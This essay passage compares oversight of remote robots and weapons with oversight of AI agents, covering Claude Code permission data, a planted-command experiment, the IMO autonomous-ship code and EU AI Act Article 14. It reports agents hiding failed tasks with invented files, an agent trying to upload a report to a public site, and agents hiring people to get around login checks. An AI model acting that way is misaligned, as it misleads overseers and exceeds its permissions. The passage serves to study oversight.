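The case raises few problems under any of the three accounts. The robot did not learn, so Matthias's gap could not arise. The chief took responsibility for the decision and did not let the blame fall on the robot's driver. The robot did what its users intended, and they understood what it would do. Yet the case caused a lasting dispute because the police had no policy on killing people with a robot. The officers had improvised within a few hours, and neither elected officials nor the public had considered whether police should have that option.

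Defenders of the decision compared it to a shot by a police sniper. They argued that if the law allowed officers to kill Johnson with a rifle, it should not matter that the officers used a robot. The grand jury's decision is consistent with this view, although grand juries do not publish their reasoning.

Critics replied that using a robot affects whether deadly force is justified. American police may generally use deadly force only against a serious threat to themselves or others. Officers who can stay behind cover and send a machine are in less danger, and may have more time to wait or to try gas. An explosion is also harder to confine than a bullet. The sniper comparison is persuasive for Johnson, who had already killed five people and might have shot more, but less so as a general rule, because officers may be tempted to use a method sooner if it is safe for them.

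San Francisco debated in advance whether police could use robots for force. A California law passed in 2021 requires local police to get elected officials' approval for their policies on military equipment, which includes ground robots. In 2022 Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed wording that would have banned the use of robots for force against anyone. The police department replaced it with wording that allowed deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was as good.

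On 29 November the board approved an amended version by eight votes to three. It required officers to first try other tactics or conclude that they would not work, and allowed only a few senior officers to authorise the robot's use. The police said they had no plans to fit robots with guns, but might send one with explosives in an extreme case. After protests, the board reversed itself a week later and temporarily banned such use.

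The approved wording made clear who could give the order, so it would have been easy to establish who was accountable for a particular killing. The supervisors disagreed about whether anyone should have that authority. That question does not depend on how autonomous the robot is, and an inquiry after a death cannot settle it.

### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" judgement

The US military has a written policy on who makes the decisions when a weapon has some autonomy. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The updated directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), also covers armed platforms that people operate remotely. It binds only the department, so police forces don't have to follow it.

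The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This category can include missiles that follow their targets unaided after launch. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input. This category also includes weapons that an operator can override, an arrangement close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

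Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Department of Defense must test the hardware and software rigorously under realistic conditions, and senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before forces use it. A remotely operated, semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator must not start selecting targets for itself. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

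The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government argued in 2018 that the word has to be flexible because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement does not require manual control. This is reasonable, since a ship's defence against incoming missiles may have only seconds to act. But the directive then sets no minimum for the time or information an operator must have. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to several concerns, including accountability.

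Focusing on who selects the target also misses some of the ways software can influence the choice. If a program recommends 50 targets and an officer approves each after a few seconds, the officer has formally selected them all, and the missiles that hit them still count as semi-autonomous. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition should treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. If the program misidentifies a school as a barracks, the approving officer may become Elish's crumple zone and take the blame for the error.

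The policy was under revision in 2026. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum's stated aims include AI systems that respect the chain of command. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that it places accountability for AI within that chain rather than with outside regulators. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July, so any later version may differ from the 2023 rules described here.

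The short deadline worried some politicians. In a letter to the department that June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing American troops by mistake. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger accidents in systems the military had put into service too quickly (Gallego, 2026). Five days after the memorandum, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that would write human judgement and ultimate human responsibility into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the same bill largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to make the most of them.

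Other governments use different words. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Britain refers to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles require clear human responsibility. These phrases do not specify how well a person must understand a weapon before being held responsible for it, which is the question the tracing condition addresses.

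### The master of a ship with nobody on board

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships that names one responsible person. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The agency expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032.

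The code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). It does not cover warships or underwater vehicles. Companies such as Fugro launch ROVs from small uncrewed vessels that are mostly well below the minimum size, although the IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships where practicable.

The full text, in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), draws on the research described earlier, defining situational awareness in the same three parts as Endsley and dividing control into the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. It also keeps the traditional office of master, or captain. Every ship must have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and in every mode. The master may work from a control centre on land, but must be on board if anyone else is.

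Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. Before taking over, a master must have enough time and information to understand the ship's situation. Only one place can control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the control centre must clearly show which one. A similar rule for lever positions could have helped the operators of the Predator over Nogales.

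The master must also check that the voyage plan is correct and approve it, even if software wrote it. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those of seafarers with the same duties, plus training in remote work. They must be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it and override it. The override must be simple, immediate and, unlike DART's collision avoidance, independent of the system it controls. If the ship leaves the conditions it was designed for, it must enter a safe state that its designers have planned, and be able to notify its operators.

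The code also requires companies that develop, deploy or operate the software to have ways to ensure accountability for it, and investigators must be able to trace the software back to those companies. Ships must keep data for at least 30 days in enough detail to reconstruct what happened, including decisions made by software. After an accident, these records could show whether the master ignored a warning or never received one.

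Much of this depends on words without numbers. Remote operators must have "ample time" to understand a situation and take over. Suppose two ships approach each other head-on at 15 knots each, and the software asks for help when they are a distance d apart. If v is their combined speed, the time left is

t = d / v

A request at 6 nautical miles leaves 12 minutes, and one at 2 miles leaves 4. Both are shorter than the time Bainbridge's plant operators took to prepare for a shift. Under the code, the national authorities that approve each ship judge whether 4 minutes is ample.

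The staffing rules also set no maximum number of ships per operator. A control centre that looks after several ships needs an approved plan for dividing the work, and authorities may have to review their approval of a centre that adds a second ship. This lets authorities account for differences between ships, but a company can also argue for a higher number each time.

The greatest risk of unfair blame comes from combining these flexible conditions with a fixed responsibility. The code requires operators to be able and prepared at all times to take over from the software "without risk to the outcome of the task". Experiments on supervision suggest that people cannot do this reliably. If an alarm comes too late, the company has failed to provide ample time, but the master is still responsible for the ship. The code does not specify how a court should divide the blame between them or who should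 pay for the damage.

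## 2023 to 2026: what the robot record predicts for AI agents

The master of an uncrewed ship has a licence and a legal duty to stay ready to take over, but the people who supervise AI agents are mostly ordinary users who answer permission requests while trying to get something else done. The most detailed figures on how they supervise are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer.

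In early 2026, Claude Code's default settings required the user to approve each action, which is close to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Users could also let it work without asking and interrupt it if needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

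Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong as users gain experience. That is plausible, but interruptions would rise somewhat anyway, because users who are asked about every action can refuse it and have less need to interrupt. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

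In 32% of sampled interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't measure how often people should have stepped in but didn't.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to carry out a particular action. Most requests are harmless, so the 3% figure doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%. To test whether users are paying attention, someone has to plant a request that they ought to refuse.

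### The planted-command experiment

Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew the project only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request had no effect.

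Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests.

With this many testers, the overall figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The decline over a session is less certain because each tester saw only one planted command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake, although knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful than usual.

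Anthropic sells the product and gains if people accept fewer interruptions. In August 2026 it began replacing most permission requests with an automated check by default, citing the experiment as support. It would therefore be useful for independent researchers to repeat the test with people working on code that matters to them. But even if real users rejected three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them.

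### Authority moves from actions to plans

The history of remote robots suggests six predictions about how people will oversee AI agents. Agents are already in wide use, so early data can support or weaken each prediction.

One prediction from the robot record is that people will give up decisions about single actions and keep those about the overall plan. Mars rover planners went from specifying movements to setting waypoints and forbidden zones, and Autosub's crew made most of their decisions before the launch. Coding agents show a similar division. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each important decision to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.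 Each instruction set off about ten actions.

This is a snapshot, so it shows where authority lies but can't show that it moved. Bomb disposal teams are also a large exception in the robot record, since they went on steering every movement for decades. They had few movements to make and good reason to worry about each one. Signal delay pushed Mars planners to rely on plans rather than steer each movement, and the number of actions AI agents take pushes the people overseeing them the same way.

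Approving a plan gives a person real authority only if the machine follows it. Spirit carried out its command sequences as written, apart from built-in safety stops, but an AI agent may depart from its plan when a step fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. If the agent then does something else, the developer has not approved what it did.

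Planning may not stay with people either. The agent already makes about 30% of planning decisions in a typical session, and in December 2025 Claude drafted waypoints for the Perseverance rover, which engineers only corrected.

### Routine approval becomes habit

The robot evidence for this prediction is mostly indirect. Bainbridge described inattentive plant operators, and the MIT study of assisted planning did not test how well people notice a bad suggestion. The planted-command experiment with AI agents tested this directly, and most people approved a command they should have refused.

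By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Either change moves a user from level 5 to something like level 6 or 7, depending on whether anyone is watching the screen.

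Users may not fall into the habit with plans, because they see fewer of them and each one differs from the last. Still, the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how well people find mistakes, since a user may reject a sound plan after realising they wanted something else. Nobody appears to have planted a dangerous step in a plan and counted how many people noticed it, so the contrast between 3% and 39% is a weaker argument for plan review than it looks.

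### Reliability weakens takeover

A supervisor who rarely has to intervene is likely to do so less effectively when the machine fails. Students operating a simulated telerobot showed this effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that it applied to experts, and the question remained open.

The closest evidence for agents comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Washington and Microsoft Research. It reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that ran to completion, 16 ended with a wrong result. On the hardest task, working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts failed. In a simpler task, the agent logged that it had put three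 items in an online shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two.

The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. To compare it with the old one, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which in simplified form is

g = (m₁ − m₂) / s

where m₁ and m₂ are the average results with the new and old displays and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. For the time taken to find an error, g was −0.65, so people were faster by about two thirds of a standard deviation. For accuracy it was only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. But when participants missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the old display, with a g of 0.85. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the job in a reasonable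 way.

These numbers are rough because the studies had so few participants. The studies tested whether people can find errors, which they must do before taking over, but not whether long experience with a reliable agent makes them worse at finding errors.

In Anthropic's session data, recovering from trouble seems to depend on understanding the work. Among sessions that ran into trouble, experts in the subject reached a verified success in 15%, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, while everyone else did so in 5 to 7%. Bainbridge expected automation to erode that understanding, but the data can't show whether using agents does.

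Unlike a pilot taking over an aircraft, a developer can often stop the agent, restore the previous version of the code and take an hour to think. Of the six predictions, this one has the least direct evidence from agents.

### Human work shifts instead of vanishing

Mindell argued that machines change human work more often than they replace it, and the teams behind Autosub and Perseverance fit that pattern.

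In Claude Code, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent writing documents or analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%. An instruction from an expert in the subject set off about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice's.

Some of this may reflect new kinds of users joining. A study of people who use an agent also can't count people who lost their jobs or were never hired. The robot record has a similar gap. An expedition that used Autosub under an ice shelf did not put a diver out of work, because no diver could have gone there. But people were already paid to write code. The evidence therefore gives good support to the prediction that work shifts for those who remain, but little basis for predicting how many will remain.

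### Irreversible acts stay with people longest

Bomb disposal teams let robots carry the disruptor, but the team leader decided when to fire it. NASA let Curiosity choose its own laser targets, a task where a bad choice wasted only a little time. If agents follow the same pattern, they will get permission to read and draft long before they get permission to pay, delete or publish.

Some products already work this way. The browser agent in the Microsoft studies must ask before it takes an irreversible action. Anthropic argues against asking about everything, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that customers depend on. Its February study estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 actions in a sample of almost a million. It is not clear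 from the estimate who decided on them.

The same study also found, however, that 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with only 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complexity is not the same as irreversibility, but people evidently don't concentrate their attention on the most demanding work.

It can also be hard to tell which acts are irreversible. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead. A safeguard stopped it. Uploading a file is an ordinary action, and only the destination would have made this upload irreversible. Bomb disposal teams faced the same problem when they pulled on an unknown wire.

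### Blame stays with operators after control has left them

Blame fell first on the pilot of the Predator over Nogales and the safety driver of the Uber car, though others had helped cause both failures. The IMO's code makes a ship's master responsible even if the software's alert comes too late.

So far, the evidence on agents concerns users' duties more than actual blame. Mitchell and colleagues point out that industry guidelines, policy recommendations and messages in AI products tell users to audit, review and double-check the systems' output, but the tools they would need to do this well are almost entirely missing. The user's approval also leaves a record, so after an accident a log would show who clicked "yes" but not that the person had already answered fifty requests that afternoon.

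The planted-command experiment should make such blame harder to defend. Negligence usually means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, and 86% of paid professionals approved the dangerous command. A company that knows this about its users can't easily treat their approval as proof that someone checked. However, a user who switches off the checks to save time has made a real choice and can fairly be held responsible for it. Until courts decide cases about agents, this prediction rests mainly on evidence from robots, aircraft and cars, and it has exceptions, such as the DART inquiry, which blamed designers and managers.

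### Where the comparison fails

Distance often kept people from controlling robots. Mindell observed that better communication links had brought people back into underwater work. An AI agent runs on a computer that its user can inspect at any moment, so there is no link to improve. The user's reading speed limits oversight instead. Anthropic found that Claude Code writes 2,400 words per turn on average. Reading that much takes about ten minutes at 240 words per minute, but the typical turn is over in 45 seconds.

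Staffing differs even more. Several groups of specialists wrote, rehearsed and approved each day's commands for a single rover, whereas one person may run several agents. By the fan-out formula, if each agent works for 45 seconds and then needs 45 seconds of checking, one person can supervise only two. Users can run ten only by checking each one less, so the ability to run many agents at once, which makes them attractive, also puts pressure on oversight. Lessons from Mars that depend on three review meetings a day won't transfer to someone working alone.

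Robot behaviour was also narrow, and people could rehearse it. JPL's engineers ran Claude's route for Perseverance through a simulator before sending it. Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do, because its makers designed it to handle tasks they had not foreseen. A test record is therefore a poorer guide for agents than it was for robots, and even Remote Agent deadlocked after about 3,000 successful runs.

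In one respect, agents are easier to oversee than robots such as Autosub2, whose actions under the ice nobody could inspect or undo. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a coding agent can work in an isolated copy of a project, where people can run tests, see every changed line and often undo the result.

An agent can also misreport its work in ways that robots did not. The Girona vehicle's two false reports of success came from measurement errors, which were unrelated to what the researchers were likely to check. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that could not complete a task hid the failure, for example by inventing a file or substituting another source for one they could not reach. They worry that models could learn which failures people tend to overlook. Training could encourage this, because a model can learn from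 its users' approvals, while Spirit's software never learned from its planners' approvals. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of good work, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards the model for smooth reports.

The robot record suggests a partial answer, which is to check the result independently of the machine's own report. In the shopping example, that means opening the cart instead of reading the log.

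Training is another difference. Bomb disposal technicians go through long, selective training, and JPL trained its staff before it handed Perseverance's schedule to software, but anyone can start using an agent in a few minutes. Many users know their own field well but may know little about the commands they are approving. A lawyer who has an agent write a script to search contracts can judge whether it found the right clauses, but perhaps not whether the script also sends the contracts elsewhere.

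Finally, agents can get people to act for them. Zhu and Cai describe an online marketplace where software can post paid jobs for humans. A February 2026 preprint they cite examined 303 jobs and traced 99 to automated channels. Some of the jobs on the site involved identity fraud or getting around login checks. The study covers one site at one moment, but it describes a risk that didn't arise with a rover's keep-out zone. An agent that can pay people can get around limits on its own tools.

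### Supporting the overseer

Proposals for better oversight differ on when human attention is most useful. Mitchell and colleagues want to protect it while the agent works. They apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that supervising them weakens the abilities people need to do it. In their view, developers and employers should treat those abilities as seriously as the agent's performance.

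Some of their remedies slow people down at chosen moments. A user might have to write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state which assumption an approval depends on. Others save the user's attention for when it matters most, by letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure nobody reviews output they stand to benefit from.

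They also propose planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did in its experiment. A few are enough to reveal a serious lapse. If a reviewer catches each error with probability p, the chance of missing three in a row is

(1 − p)³

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors has a 0.1% chance of missing three in a row, compared with about 86% for one who catches 5%. Three misses in a row would therefore be a good reason to give someone a break. Mitchell and her colleagues accept that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could misuse the results to judge performance.

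One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her colleagues reply that people judge the pages a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions while a longer plan is still running. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users gives the objection some support. It is too early to say how much supervising agents erodes people's skills, because much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

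The Microsoft studies support Mitchell and her colleagues against another objection, that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. In those studies, a clearer display saved time without making people meaningfully more accurate. But the studies don't show that friction, breaks or practice would work better. Users may also dislike a tool that deliberately slows them down, and a company that adds friction could lose customers to one that doesn't.

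### Limits beforehand and inspection afterwards

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that checking every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, and that checking only overall patterns comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. They therefore put the most weight on three of Sheridan's five supervisory functions, planning and teaching before the agent starts and learning after it finishes.

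Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason, such as the slot being taken or the topic seeming minor. Most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader considers supervising students one of her main duties and would object to the pattern, but no single refusal would have revealed it. She might well have approved every refusal if the agent had asked her about each one.

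To prevent this, the user writes what Baum and his colleagues call a normative agenda. It states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values and obligations matter when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards the user compares the record with the agenda and revises the agenda. In the example, the leader might add that students get priority and that the agent must ask her before refusing the same student twice.

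Mars planners have worked in a similar way for years, setting limits before a drive and adjusting them afterwards. But people can think about a danger in advance and still write a rule that doesn't fit the situation. If Autosub2 aborted, the rule that would have saved it in open water pinned it against the ice. DART's rule about when to start measuring distance contributed to its collision.

Baum and colleagues connect their proposal to meaningful human control, and use it to work out who must answer for harm. The user always owes an explanation for harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. Blame is appropriate only if they can neither justify the agenda nor offer an excuse. If the agent ignored a sound agenda, the company that supplied the agent must answer too. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm. Separating the duty to explain from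 blame could protect users from becoming Elish's crumple zone, but only if employers and the public also keep the two apart.

An organisation could write an agenda and file regular inspection reports, yet have no more control than before. Baum and his colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that inspection takes time a busy user may not have. Their account covers one person in charge of one or more agents, but not agents that several people share or that negotiate with each other.

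The two remedies are less opposed than they seem, because reading an agent's record afterwards also takes attention and skill. Someone who inspects a hundred harmless records may become as careless as someone who approves a hundred harmless commands. Both papers rely on earlier research and theory, and neither tests its remedy on people supervising agents.

### Levels of autonomy for agents

Other researchers have returned to ranked scales. In 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels of autonomy for agents. Anthropic summarises the levels as based on the user's role, from operator to observer. Naming levels after what the person does avoids one weakness of older scales, which mainly described the computer. Mitchell and colleagues object that accounts of the user's changing role still leave out how much each step demands of that person. An approver, for example, has to remember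 the plan, know what the agent has already done and foresee what the next action will cause.

Zhu and Cai reject a single ladder of levels, much as the Defense Science Board did for robots in 2012. They would instead describe an agent by what it has permission to change, how long its tasks and permissions last, and how directly its actions affect the outside world. These can vary separately, so a single level would hide differences between agents. For example, an agent that reads one company's files every night for a year has long-lasting but narrow authority, while one that makes a single bank transfer has brief authority with serious effects.

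Their rule is to widen an agent's authority only where there is evidence that people can trace its actions, limit them, detect failures and recover safely. One good demonstration isn't enough, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only about a 36% chance of completing 20 tasks without a failure, if its failures are independent. NASA followed a similar rule when it introduced Curiosity's targeting software in stages. The rule is harder to apply to a commercial agent, because each customer gives it different tools and permissions, so evidence from one setting may not hold in another.

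### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the act classifies as high-risk, but the requirement does not apply yet. The act does not automatically classify agents as high-risk, so many coding assistants will probably fall outside the article.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the level of autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

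- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Most of these would be familiar to a designer of remote robots. SUPERMAN had a stop button in the 1970s, and Bainbridge warned about attention in 1983. Halting in a safe state is harder than it sounds, as the loss of Autosub2 suggests. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in worse condition than if the agent had never started or had finished.

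The article requires that people be able to do these things, but sets no standard for how often they succeed. A provider could warn users about over-reliance and supply a stop button, and the users might still approve 86% of dangerous commands. It is debatable whether such oversight counts as "effective". Baum and colleagues think that preset limits, inspection and triggers for human intervention could together satisfy the article. They add that if nobody can yet build agents that allow such oversight, organisations should postpone high-risk uses.

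Anthropic argues that lawmakers should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but its data and the robot record both support it. Article 14 imposes no such general rule. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. A second reviewer helps only if both pay attention. Two reviewers who each independently caught 13.6% of errors would together catch about 25%.

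These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on how providers should manage quality, and the others were still in development.
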